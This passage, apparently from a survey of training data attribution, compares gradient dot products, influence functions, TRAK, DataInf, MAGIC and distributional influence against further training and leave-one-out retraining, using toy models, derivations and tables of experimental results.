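Running this measure for every training example would be very expensive, so Wei and colleagues asked what happens if we approximate it. Let R(θ) be the total training loss. Further training looks for a change Δ in the parameters that makes R(θf + Δ) small. If the training is brief, Δ is small too, and we can replace R with a straight-line approximation plus a penalty for moving away:

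R(θf) + ∇R(θf)ᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

At the minimum, the gradient with respect to Δ is zero, so ∇R + λΔ = 0 and Δ = −∇R/λ. This is the same as one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ.

Without example i, the total gradient is ∇R − ∇Lᵢ, and the change is −(∇R − ∇Lᵢ)/λ. Subtracting the full-data change from this cancels ∇R and leaves ∇Lᵢ/λ. Multiplying by the gradient of the evaluation function gives

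aᵢ ≈ (1/λ) ∇g(z, θf)ᵀ ∇Lᵢ(θf)

Apart from the constant 1/λ, which is the same for all examples, this is the dot product of two gradients at the finished model. It is called Grad-Dot and is equivalent to TracIn with only the last checkpoint. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) obtained this kind of score by considering how much an additional training step on one input would change the output on another. A variant called Grad-Cos divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, though nothing in the derivation justifies doing so.

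When g is the loss, the dot product is the same whichever example we call the training example. This suggests that, instead of doing one run per training example, an investigator can train on the test case and see how the loss on each training example changes. Wei and colleagues mention this shortcut in connection with other researchers' work. Direct measurements give the symmetry some support. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on single examples and recording the effect on others. For convolutional networks trained on clothing pictures and fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the effects were roughly the same in both directions.

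### Keeping the curvature gives influence functions

A better approximation to R includes its curvature. The quantity to minimize is then

R(θf) + ∇RᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

where H is the Hessian of R at the finished model. The penalty is the same as damping, so λ has to be large enough to offset any negative curvature. It also keeps Δ in the region where the approximation is reasonable.

Now reduce the weight of example i by ε. At the minimum,

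∇R − ε∇Lᵢ + (H − ε∇²Lᵢ + λI)Δ = 0

When ε is zero, the solution is Δ₀ = −(H + λI)⁻¹∇R, which approximates the effect of further training on all the data. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

dΔ/dε = (H + λI)⁻¹(∇Lᵢ + ∇²Lᵢ Δ₀)

If the finished model is at a minimum, ∇R and Δ₀ are both zero, and the formula is the usual influence function with damping. If training stopped early, there is an extra term, ∇²LᵢΔ₀. Together, the two terms in the second pair of brackets are approximately the example's gradient after the model has moved by Δ₀. So the correction amounts to training the model a little further on all the data and calculating the example's gradient there.

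Koh and Liang left this term out, reasoning that it is small near a minimum. Wei and colleagues derive it but also leave it out of their experiments, to stay consistent with existing methods. They suggest it as a starting point for better methods.

The half-trained two-example model illustrates the formulas. The table gives the sensitivity to example A after different amounts of further training at a learning rate of 0.1, along with estimates for removing A completely. For k steps, the damping λ is 1/(0.1k), by the earlier rule that matches damping to the length of training.

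| Further steps | Actual sensitivity | Dot product | Influence function | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.320 | 0.229 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 1.600 | 0.533 | 0.178 |
| Until convergence | 0.800 | no limit | 0.800 | 0 |

The dot product is exact for one step, but then keeps growing at the same rate because it ignores that the loss levels off. The influence function is too low at first but ends at the right value. This is partly luck, because example B's gradient is zero at (0.2, 0.2), so the run without example A never moves and using the wrong curvature for it causes no error.

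The extra term makes the estimates worse here. It gives a more accurate derivative, but the derivative is a poor guide to removal. Once this model has converged, a small change in example A's weight has no effect, but removing the example completely lowers the prediction by 0.8.

### TRAK, EK-FAC and DataInf

Most recent methods use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which needs only the gradients of the model's outputs. Let hᵢ be the gradient of the output on example i, eᵢ the slope of the loss as that output changes, and vᵢ the curvature of the loss as it changes. For a model at a minimum, the estimated change in the parameters after removing example i is

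eᵢ(Σⱼ vⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹hᵢ

Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and EK-FAC are different ways of approximating this.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, normally averages over several trained models. Wei and colleagues had only the finished model, so they had to use that one alone. Their version compresses the gradients with a random projection, sets every vⱼ to 1 and uses no damping.

DataInf, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the gradients of the loss instead of the gradients of the output. It also replaces the inverse of an average over examples with an average of inverses, which is much easier to calculate but not equivalent. The result is a dot product with a different weight for each layer, minus a correction. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between DataInf and Grad-Dot was usually above 0.95, so the correction seems to have been small.

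### How closely the scores match further training

Wei and colleagues tested these methods on four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. Two of the tabular datasets, Concrete and Energy, are regression tasks in which the model predicts the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings. The other two, FICO and Folktables, are classification tasks. In Folktables, the model predicts whether people in Massachusetts earned more than $50,000 a year. The text dataset, SST-2, contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

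| Data | Model | Original epochs | Further epochs | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Energy | Multilayer perceptron | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| FICO | Multilayer perceptron | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Folktables | Multilayer perceptron | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 19 | 1 | 50 |

Wei and colleagues chose the left-out examples at random and repeated each run with 100 random orders of the training data. For BERT, measuring the sensitivity to just 50 examples took 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). All the experiments together took about 3,000 GPU-hours. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 orders, so a similar study could use less computation. Wei and colleagues also suggest using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

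For each test case, they used cosine similarity to compare a method's list of scores with the list from further training. Cosine similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the lists are orthogonal. It doesn't depend on the lists' overall scale, but unlike Pearson correlation, it is affected by a constant offset between them.

Grad-Dot's similarity to further training was among the highest of any method at first, but declined as training continued. DataInf behaved almost the same way. Grad-Cos also declined and was generally worse than Grad-Dot.

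Some of the early agreement comes from how Wei and colleagues removed the examples. With plain gradient descent, subtracting 1/n of an example's loss from the first batch changes the parameters by the learning rate times ∇Lᵢ/n, whatever else is in the batch. For a small step, the change in the output is proportional to the Grad-Dot score, apart from the average they subtracted. High similarity at the start mostly confirms this algebra, so how long the similarity lasts is more informative.

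It fades because Grad-Dot assumes that an example's effect grows steadily in every direction. The effect soon levels off along steeply curved directions, so Grad-Dot increasingly overrates examples that act along them.

Influence functions, which account for curvature, had a steadier similarity to further training. When they were computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA, the similarity didn't decline in the main experiments and sometimes rose. On Folktables, the conjugate gradient version eventually overtook the first-order scores. But influence functions never matched further training as closely as the first-order methods did at their best. When Wei and colleagues used Adam instead of plain gradient descent for further training, the results were broadly similar, though the similarity of influence functions also peaked and declined on Concrete and Energy.

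The choice of damping may account for some of this gap. As λ grows, (H + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ, and the influence function turns into Grad-Dot. Wei and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 for conjugate gradients and LiSSA, and found that the similarity increased with damping. Under the rule λ = 1/(learning rate × steps), a damping of 0.01 and the learning rate of 0.03 they used on Concrete correspond to about 3,300 steps, or roughly 400 of the 500 epochs. It is therefore unsurprising that the estimates poorly matched the first few epochs. A fairer comparison would vary the damping with the length of training.

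Among the other influence methods, EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but worse on the other three datasets. LiSSA did consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton version. The single-model version of TRAK matched poorly, perhaps because TRAK relies heavily on averaging over models.

All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. The true scores were also distributed differently. They were spread fairly evenly on both sides of zero for the tabular datasets FICO and Folktables, but for the text dataset SST-2 almost all were close to zero, with only one or two large values at each end. Wei and colleagues don't fully explain the poor match on the image and text datasets, and they accept that it may be too weak to call the methods similar to further training there.

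This limits the claim that gradient methods approximate further training. They are derived as approximations to it, and on tabular datasets they often approximated it in practice. The evidence is weak for the datasets most like those people want to audit.

### The same scores against retraining

Wei and colleagues also compared the scores for Concrete and Energy with the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch. The scores and the finished models were the same as before and only the ground truth had changed, but this time the scores had almost no relationship to it.

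If a list of scores agrees well with further training but not at all with retraining, the two ground truths must disagree. For example, if the scores have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with further training and 0 with retraining, the similarity between further training and retraining can be at most 0.44. The result is therefore evidence that contribution and sensitivity differ in real networks, as they do in the two-example model.

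This result fits with Bae and colleagues' conclusion that influence estimates and retraining disagree mainly because they answer different questions. But the effect of removing one row and retraining from scratch can be tiny compared with the random variation between runs, which would lower the similarity even if the two questions had the same answer. Both networks were also small.

Despite this result, final-model scores may contain some information about contribution. The scores that Sindlinger and colleagues checked against retraining all came from the last checkpoint, and the high-scoring examples were relevant on average.

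### Wrong labels

To show that sensitivity is useful, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20 per cent of the examples they were testing and checked whether they could identify the flipped ones through one epoch of further training. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

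| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| FICO | 0.758 |
| Folktables | 0.627 |
| SST-2 | 0.995 |

The measure separated mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones almost perfectly on SST-2, but not much better than guessing on Folktables. Wei and colleagues take these results to support using further training as a standard. The results do show that the measure detects something real. But, as in earlier tests of this kind, wrong labels usually produce large losses and large gradients, so sorting the examples by loss might find many of the same errors.

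### Examples the model has already fitted

The link between loss and sensitivity also causes the measure's most serious problem. Li and colleagues show that gradient-based scores contain a factor they call the training signal, the slope of the loss as the model's output on the training example changes. With the usual classification loss, the signal for the correct class is the predicted probability minus 1. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the signal is −0.4. At 0.999 it is −0.001, which makes the score 400 times smaller if nothing else changes.

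A better approximation won't fix this, because an example whose gradient has almost vanished, like example A in the fully trained two-example model, has little effect even when the model is actually trained further. A score near zero can mean either that the example taught the model nothing or that the model has learned it completely.

A partial exception is an example that the model would forget with further training on the other data. Keeping the example in the data prevents this, so the model is sensitive to it. The extra term in the influence function captures this effect because it depends on how the example's gradient changes as the model's parameters change. But when a classifier is already very confident, the slope and curvature of the loss are both close to zero, so this term may also be tiny.

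*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes a similar problem with using gradients to find the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. It suggests that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well.

Conversely, examples that the model fits badly can dominate the rankings. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the examples with the highest influence scores are often mislabelled or unusual. Its experiments therefore use Grad-Cos, which divides by the length of the gradient so that large losses don't dominate. But Grad-Cos can also give a high score to an example whose gradient is tiny but points in the right direction, even though training on that example would barely change the model. Grad-Cos may therefore find examples that are more relevant but be a worse estimate of sensitivity.

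Wei and colleagues found that the same two of the 50 training phrases had the most influence for almost every test sentence in SST-2: the negative "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive "a fresh infusion". They infer that these two were the most important of the 50 for BERT to learn in order to classify sentiment in general. That is a claim about contribution, which results from further training can't support. The two phrases may have had the most influence because BERT hadn't finished learning them. Wei and colleagues point out that the first is difficult because "hits" is normally a positive word.

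### How much further training, and of what kind

The measure also depends on how long the further training lasts. The effect of one example may be too small to detect if the training is too short, and the result describes a different model from the one under investigation if it is too long. Wei and colleagues leave the right length as an open question, and suggest that how well the gradient approximations hold may provide part of the answer.

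That suggestion is circular. It would favour the amounts of training at which the gradient methods look accurate, so the measure could no longer test them independently. The paper also reasons this way elsewhere. It justifies choosing further training partly by saying that existing methods approximate it, and it counts the closer match after averaging as support for averaging.

Further training and averaging both have better justifications. Further training uses an ordinary loss and optimizer, unlike the PBRF, which Bae and colleagues designed around influence functions. It is also something people routinely do to models. Averaging makes sense because nobody knows the order of the data in advance.

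When someone is about to fine-tune a model, their plan determines how long to train when measuring sensitivity. Without a plan, reporting the sensitivity at several lengths would be more informative than picking one. Researchers already use very different amounts of training. The tail-patch test in *LoRIF* (2026) gives the finished model a single extra step on the highest-ranked examples, while Wei and colleagues trained for up to 500 epochs.

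Training also requires choosing an optimizer and a batch size. Wei and colleagues found that the gradient methods compared with one another in much the same way under Adam, but they did not show that individual examples kept their scores. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested this more directly by measuring how sensitive language models learning arithmetic were to blocks of training text over short periods of training. When the random seed, batch size or optimizer changed, the rank correlation between the scores for the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09.

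## 2025, one particular model or the average over training runs

Randomness in training makes contribution as hard to determine as sensitivity. Most neural networks start from random parameters and are trained on their data in a random order, so a developer who trains twice on the same data gets two different models. If the developer retrains without one example and the output changes, the cause may be the missing example or the new random numbers.

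### How much the effect of one example varies

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how often a single example's effect stands out from this variation. They used only 150 handwritten digits from three MNIST classes and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, so that they could retrain without each image in turn. For each comparison, they trained ten networks with the image and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each network.

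They then calculated a p-value for every pair of training and test images. A p-value is small when chance alone would rarely produce a change in loss as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call an effect significant if the value is below 0.05. These are the averages for a small convolutional network:

| Data | Different initialisations | Different data orders |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | 0.331 | 0.025 |
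| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Initialisation caused more of the variation than data order. Effects were less reliable in a larger model. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on the same digits from a fixed starting point, the average p-value was 0.786, compared with 0.025 for the small network. A few pairs of images had a reliable effect in every experiment with convolutional networks, but almost none did with the transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for the reliable pairs, which an investigator can find only by training many models.

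A stable score can still be inaccurate. On the digits, Grad-Cos scores were stable across initialisations, with an average p-value of 0.003, but the effects of retraining were far less consistent. Even when averaged, the scores from influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos had no clear correlation with the average effect of leaving an image out, though they did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on that image. This is further evidence that these methods describe local changes to a finished model.

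The p-values may make the effects of removal look less consistent than they are. The test compares every model trained with the image against every model trained without it, including pairs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the initialisation and data order). Suppose three seeds give test losses of 1, 2 and 3 with an image, and 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 without it. Comparing runs with the same seed shows that removing the image raises the loss by 0.1 every time, but the differences across all pairs range from −1.9 to 2.1.

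### Fixing the random choices

Comparing runs with the same seed is the basis of single-model attribution, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced in *MAGIC*. They start from the error in predicting what a retrained model will do. Let f be the output of a model trained on some altered dataset, which varies from run to run, and let p be a method's prediction of it. Writing E for the average over runs, the expected squared error is

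E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average output correctly. The second is the variance of the output between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom call it irreducible because it doesn't depend on the method, and no knowledge of the dataset can remove it.

Both terms appear in the two-example model if its starting point is random. Suppose training is equally likely to start at (0, 0) or (3, 1). Trained without example A, the model predicts 0 from the first start and 2 from the second. The best single prediction is the average, 1, which has a squared error of 1 from either start. A prediction of 0.5 would have an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is reducible.

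If the investigator knows the starting point, the second term disappears. Single-model attribution fixes the initialisation, the data order and every other random choice, so a given set of example weights always produces the same model, and an example's contribution to that model is a single number. Example A's contribution is 1 from the first start and −1 from the second.

To keep the data order fixed, a developer can set an example's weight to zero instead of deleting it from the list. Deleting it while keeping the same batch size would move every later example up one place, and some into a different batch. Ilyas and Engstrom define removal as setting the weight to zero.

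### How MAGIC calculates the derivative

MAGIC is an exact form of unrolled differentiation. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 in the original run, and let βᵢ be the derivative of the final output with respect to that weight. For a set S of examples, the estimate is

contribution of S ≈ sum of βᵢ over the examples in S

To find the derivatives, Ilyas and Engstrom use an algorithm called REPLAY, which goes through the training run backwards. Let sₜ be the complete state of training after step t. For an optimizer such as Adam, this includes running averages of past gradients as well as the parameters. REPLAY starts with Δ_T, the gradient of the output with respect to the final state, and does the following for each step, from the last to the first:

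1. It loads the state sₜ and the batch of examples that training used next.
2. For each example in the batch, it adds Δₜ₊₁ᵀ(∂sₜ₊₁/∂wᵢ) to βᵢ. This is the effect of the example's weight through that one step.
3. It calculates Δₜ = (∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ)ᵀΔₜ₊₁, which is the gradient of the output with respect to the earlier state.

Hara and colleagues had also worked backwards, but they stored the parameters from every step. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for imitation learning, explains how REPLAY avoids this. REPLAY keeps only some checkpoints and recomputes any state in between by repeating the training steps from the last checkpoint before it. The number of states it holds in memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps requires roughly 14 copies instead of 10,000.

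One backward pass in MAGIC gives the derivative of a single output with respect to every training example. Ilyas and Engstrom say this takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for a CIFAR-10 network. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer than that for a single test image, but their running time hardly increases with more test images, whereas MAGIC needs a new pass for each one.

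*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* shows how to reduce this computation when there are many test cases. A single pass can differentiate any weighted sum of outputs, so a few well-chosen sums can provide approximate scores for all the test cases. The paper gives one procedure, MAGE, for recovering the scores and another, SPELL, for predicting the effects of removing data. Both outperformed the alternatives tested on a CIFAR-10 network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

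### Why training has to be smooth

A derivative is useful for prediction only if the change in output is roughly proportional to the change in an example's weight. Raising the weight by 2 per cent, for instance, should change the output by about twice as much as raising it by 1 per cent. Ilyas and Engstrom call training smooth when small changes in the example weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Without smoothness, even an exact derivative can fail to predict the effect of a tiny change in weight.

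Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers may have to modify them. For example, Adam divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the root to keep the derivatives from growing too large. In their image network, they combine features with log-sum-exp, a smooth formula without the sharp corners of an ordinary maximum.

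They also found that training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the initial parameters is often enough to make the rest of training smooth. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. In all these cases, the investigator needs control of the training procedure. MAGIC can't explain a model downloaded without its training code, and a developer who changes the procedure to make it smooth will get scores for a different model from the one already in use.

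### Results for random deletions

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with the same random choices, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on each test case. They compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC.

| Model | Training data | Correlation for MAGIC, 1% removed | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.96 | 0.25 |
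| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 300,000 instruction examples | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, while the earlier methods' predictions were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same graph.

The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage. TRAK was built to predict average behaviour over training runs, so some of the gap comes from testing on one particular run. Still, MAGIC's result shows that an example's contribution to a specific neural network can be predictable, even when retraining with new seeds would make that contribution look like noise.

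The estimates became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, up to 20 per cent. They attribute this to curvature in how the output depends on the weights, which a first-order estimate ignores. Even an exact derivative can badly underestimate the effect of a removal, as it did in the ten-step run of the two-example model. The estimates worked much better on CIFAR-10, probably because training on the remaining 49,500 photographs went much as it had on the full set.

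Long runs are a more serious problem. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch for 30,518 steps on web text and arithmetic. The gradient that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined.

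Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but not accurate. Their correlation with retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models each, neither was distinguishable from chance. MAGIC worked well over short stretches of the same kind of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was at least 0.99 in three windows of 100 steps and at least 0.86 in a fourth. Those scores treat the checkpoint at the start of the window as the initial parameters, so they measure contribution within the window, not over the model's whole history.

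### Influence on the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the opposite approach to randomness. They treat a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, and ask how the distribution changes when an example is missing. They call the size of this change the example's distributional influence. It depends on how one measures the difference between two distributions, and they suggest three ways:

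- Mean influence is the average output with the example minus the average output without it.
- Variance influence is the increase in the variance of the output when the example is missing.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of outputs from each, we can sort both lists, pair them off in order, and take the square root of the average squared difference.

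These measures give different rankings for the two-example model when its starting point is random. Training on both examples leads to a prediction of 1 from either starting point. Without example B, training from (3, 1) ends at (2, 0), where the prediction is 2.

| Example removed | Prediction from (0, 0) | Prediction from (3, 1) | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
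| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Example B has the larger effect on the mean, but example A has the larger effect as measured by Wasserstein distance. Removing A leaves the average prediction at 1, even though it changes the prediction in every run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the same thing with neural networks that fit a curve to a few points in one dimension. Removing the point x₃₀ moves the average prediction at a test location the most. The most influential point by Wasserstein distance is x₃₁. Removing it moves the average only modestly but makes the predictions of different runs spread out sharply. An investigator looking only at averages could miss that x₃₁ makes the runs agree.

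They also compared rankings of 20 random subsets of training data for two real tasks, measuring the effects by retraining. The most influential tenth by mean and the most influential tenth by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47 per cent on Concrete and 54 per cent on MNIST. For mean and variance, the overlap was 8 per cent on Concrete and 11 per cent on MNIST, about what two unrelated rankings would give. These figures are rough because a tenth of 20 subsets is only two, but they are averaged over many test cases.

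Changes in variance are also harder to predict. In these experiments, only exact unrolled differentiation captured them, but the influence functions that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested did not. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* proposes a related score that measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when training examples are missing.

### Is leave-one-out retraining too noisy to use?

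Removing a single example can change the distribution very little. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this explains many of the near-zero correlations between attribution scores and leave-one-out retraining. They trained a small network on the Concrete dataset with 500 seeds, then repeated this four times, leaving out a different example each time. They used unrolled differentiation to predict each retrained network's output for one test input.

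The predicted and actual outputs had almost no correlation for individual networks, but the correlation for the averages rose towards 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds. The original and retrained networks used different seeds, so the seeds didn't need to match. With only four removed examples, the experiment shows that a signal can exist but doesn't give a good estimate of the method's accuracy. The difference between contribution and sensitivity also remains, because unrolled differentiation estimates contribution.

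Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested whether influence functions are better at predicting averages than individual runs. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove. In one version, each model had its own list, based on its own scores. In the other, all ten models shared a list based on the average scores. They then retrained every model with its original seed.

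Both versions improved accuracy, but the shared list improved it more on average. If the scores had predicted each run perfectly, the separate lists would have done at least as well. So influence functions seem to capture an average effect better than a run-specific one. Part of the advantage may also come from averaging ten scores, which cancels some of their errors. The experiment reveals a weakness of influence functions, not of single-model attribution, since MAGIC can predict individual runs accurately when training is smooth and short enough.

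### When a final-model formula matches the training run

Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions without assuming strict convexity. They prove that if stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum θ*, the response from unrolled differentiation approaches

H⁺∇Lᵢ(θ*) + a component in the flat directions

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. H⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature where it isn't zero and ignores the directions where it is. The first term is the influence function at the minimum that this run reached. The flat component depends on the history of the run and need not settle down at all.

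The theorem holds with probability one, provided training draws its batches independently at random and the following assumptions hold:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change gradually as the parameters move.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, satisfies both conditions.
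- The parameters and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the total loss is flat. Otherwise its effect would keep accumulating.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima don't come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Close to the minima, continuous gradient descent converges fast enough, and does so uniformly from all nearby starting points.

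The loss can have many minima, which can lie along valleys. For a small network trained on Concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. In that experiment, the flat component had almost no effect on the predicted outputs. The component is exactly zero for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression.

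The theorem connects two derivatives but doesn't show how well either predicts the effect of removing an example completely. It is therefore consistent with the earlier conclusion that nobody can work out contribution from the finished model and the data alone. In the two-example model, anyone with the finished model can calculate the derivative with respect to example A's weight, which is 0 from either start, but the effect of removing A completely still depends on the start.

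Removing an example in practice also changes its weight by a fixed amount, however small. In the theorem, the change in weight shrinks to zero before the training time grows. If we remove an example and keep training for a long time, the run may end up near a different minimum, as the exponential divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured would suggest. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that this can happen even with every random choice fixed.

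They respond that the predictions may still be right as a group. If we shift each of many trained models by its influence function, the shifted models may have nearly the same distribution as retrained ones, although each poorly predicts its own rerun. A second theorem supports this without referring to a training run. It assumes that the final parameters follow a distribution that favours low loss ever more strongly, and that the removed example's loss is the same at every global minimum. Shifting the models by their influence functions is then the best approximation of its kind for small changes in the example's weight. Neither theorem proves that the distributions match after the example is fully removed.

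A final-model formula can therefore estimate contribution when training has reached a minimum, the output barely depends on the flat directions, and the removal is small enough for a derivative to predict its effect. An investigator can partly test the first condition by checking that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero. Large language models often fail this test because their developers stop training early. The growing gradients in *MathaMAGICal* are also hard to reconcile with a bounded response.

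### Who needs which answer

The result for one seed and the average over seeds both measure contribution, because both come from comparing complete training runs from the initial parameters. Wei and colleagues instead average over data orders in further training, which gives an average sensitivity.

Averaging an example's contribution over every seed gives its mean influence, but the contribution for each seed can't be recovered from that mean. In the two-example model, example A's contribution averages 0, though it is not 0 from either start.

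Someone investigating a particular model needs the answer for that model's seed. Suppose a company's chatbot has given a customer dangerous advice, and the company wants to know whether one document was responsible. The document's average effect over other runs doesn't settle this, because those runs would have produced different chatbots.

A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average, since the next run will use new random numbers. Scores that are exactly right for one past run could still be a poor guide to the next, as the near-zero correlations between seeds in *MathaMAGICal* suggest. In that paper, patterns for whole categories of data were much more consistent across runs. For instance, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run tested.

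The developer can also check a whole category directly. *MathaMAGICal* continued training a 152-million-parameter model from a checkpoint at which it had just begun to solve a new type of problem. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 when the same amount of randomly chosen data was left out instead. This held across three seeds, which would be far too few to detect the effect of one document.

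The spread matters most to someone who wants consistent behavior across runs, or who worries about a failure that appears in only a few runs. An example that prevents such failures could have a mean influence close to zero even though removing it would make the next run much riskier.

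## 2026, how the choice of counterfactual changes the ranking of examples

In September 2026, Li and colleagues argued that attribution methods often give different results because they use different counterfactuals, and that researchers too readily blame approximation error.

Their three choices, which together they call a specification, are the behaviour to measure (B), the change to the example (P) and the training process that follows (T). If θₖ stands for the parameters that T produces after the change to example k, then the influence of that example on test case q is

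influence = average of [B(q, θₖ) − B(q, θf)]

where the average covers any randomness in training.

Contribution and sensitivity differ in where T starts, which is θ₀ for contribution and θf for sensitivity. The formula subtracts the finished model's output even when T is further training, but this doesn't change how the examples rank for a given test case, as in Koh and Liang's check.

In the two-example model, changing any one of the three choices reduces the effect of example A from 1 to 0. In every row, training runs until the parameters settle.

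| Behaviour | Change to example A | Training process | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the test point | Remove it | Retrain from (0, 0) | 1 |
| Half the squared error, with test label 0.5 | Remove it | Retrain from (0, 0) | 0 |
| Prediction for the test point | Reduce its weight by 1% | Retrain from (0, 0) | 0 |
| Prediction for the test point | Remove it | Train further from (1, 1) | 0 |

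### The specifications of common methods

Li and colleagues worked out which specification each family of methods implies:

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the example | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output on the test case | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the test case | Increase its weight | One step |
| Trajectory-based | Loss on the test case | Increase its weight | Add up effects along the run |
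| Influence functions | Loss on the test case | Increase its weight very slightly | Settle at a nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove it | Retrain |

Feature similarity is the dot product of the features that a model computes for the training example and for the test case. Li and colleagues construct a counterfactual for this score, although its definition has no obvious one. They freeze the features, put a linear layer on top, and take one gradient step that raises the layer's output on the training example. The output on the test case then changes in proportion to the dot product. Nobody trains models this way, but the construction shows that the score ignores labels. A photograph of a dog gets the same score whether its label is "dog" or "cat".

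Gradient similarity is the Grad-Dot score, which estimates sensitivity after a single step. It depends on the label because the label affects the gradient.

The trajectory row covers both TracIn and unrolled differentiation, which can give very different values. After ten steps in the two-example model, TracIn gives example A a score of 0.893, while the unrolled derivative is 0.268. The table would be clearer with a row for each.

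The influence function row assumes that the parameters settle at a minimum close to the finished model. Damping also changes this process by holding the parameters closer to where they started. The last row is contribution.

### Mismatch or error

Li and colleagues distinguish specification mismatch, where two methods estimate different quantities, from approximation error, where a method estimates its intended quantity inaccurately. To find out which caused a disagreement between two rankings, an investigator should first write down both methods' specifications. If the specifications differ, the rankings can disagree even when both are exact. If they match, at least one method is inaccurate, and finding out which requires an exact calculation under the same specification.

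When exact calculations are possible, another check is to make the change smaller. A first-order estimate should approach the exact answer as the learning rate or the change in weight shrinks. If two methods still disagree when the change is tiny, they are probably estimating different things.

The right label also depends on what the investigator wanted to know. Example A's unrolled derivative is exactly right for a tiny change in weight but badly wrong for removal. In the table, influence functions count as a method for tiny changes in weight, so a poor match with removal is labeled mismatch. But Koh and Liang proposed them as approximations to removal, and by that standard the same poor match is approximation error. Because anyone can excuse a method's failure by choosing a narrower specification afterwards, researchers should state the specification before they run the test.

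Li and colleagues say Bae and colleagues showed that a tiny reweighting is a different intervention from removal. But in Bae and colleagues' measurements on image networks, most of the disagreement came from the starting point, damping and early stopping, all parts of the training process.

### Exact rankings in a convex model

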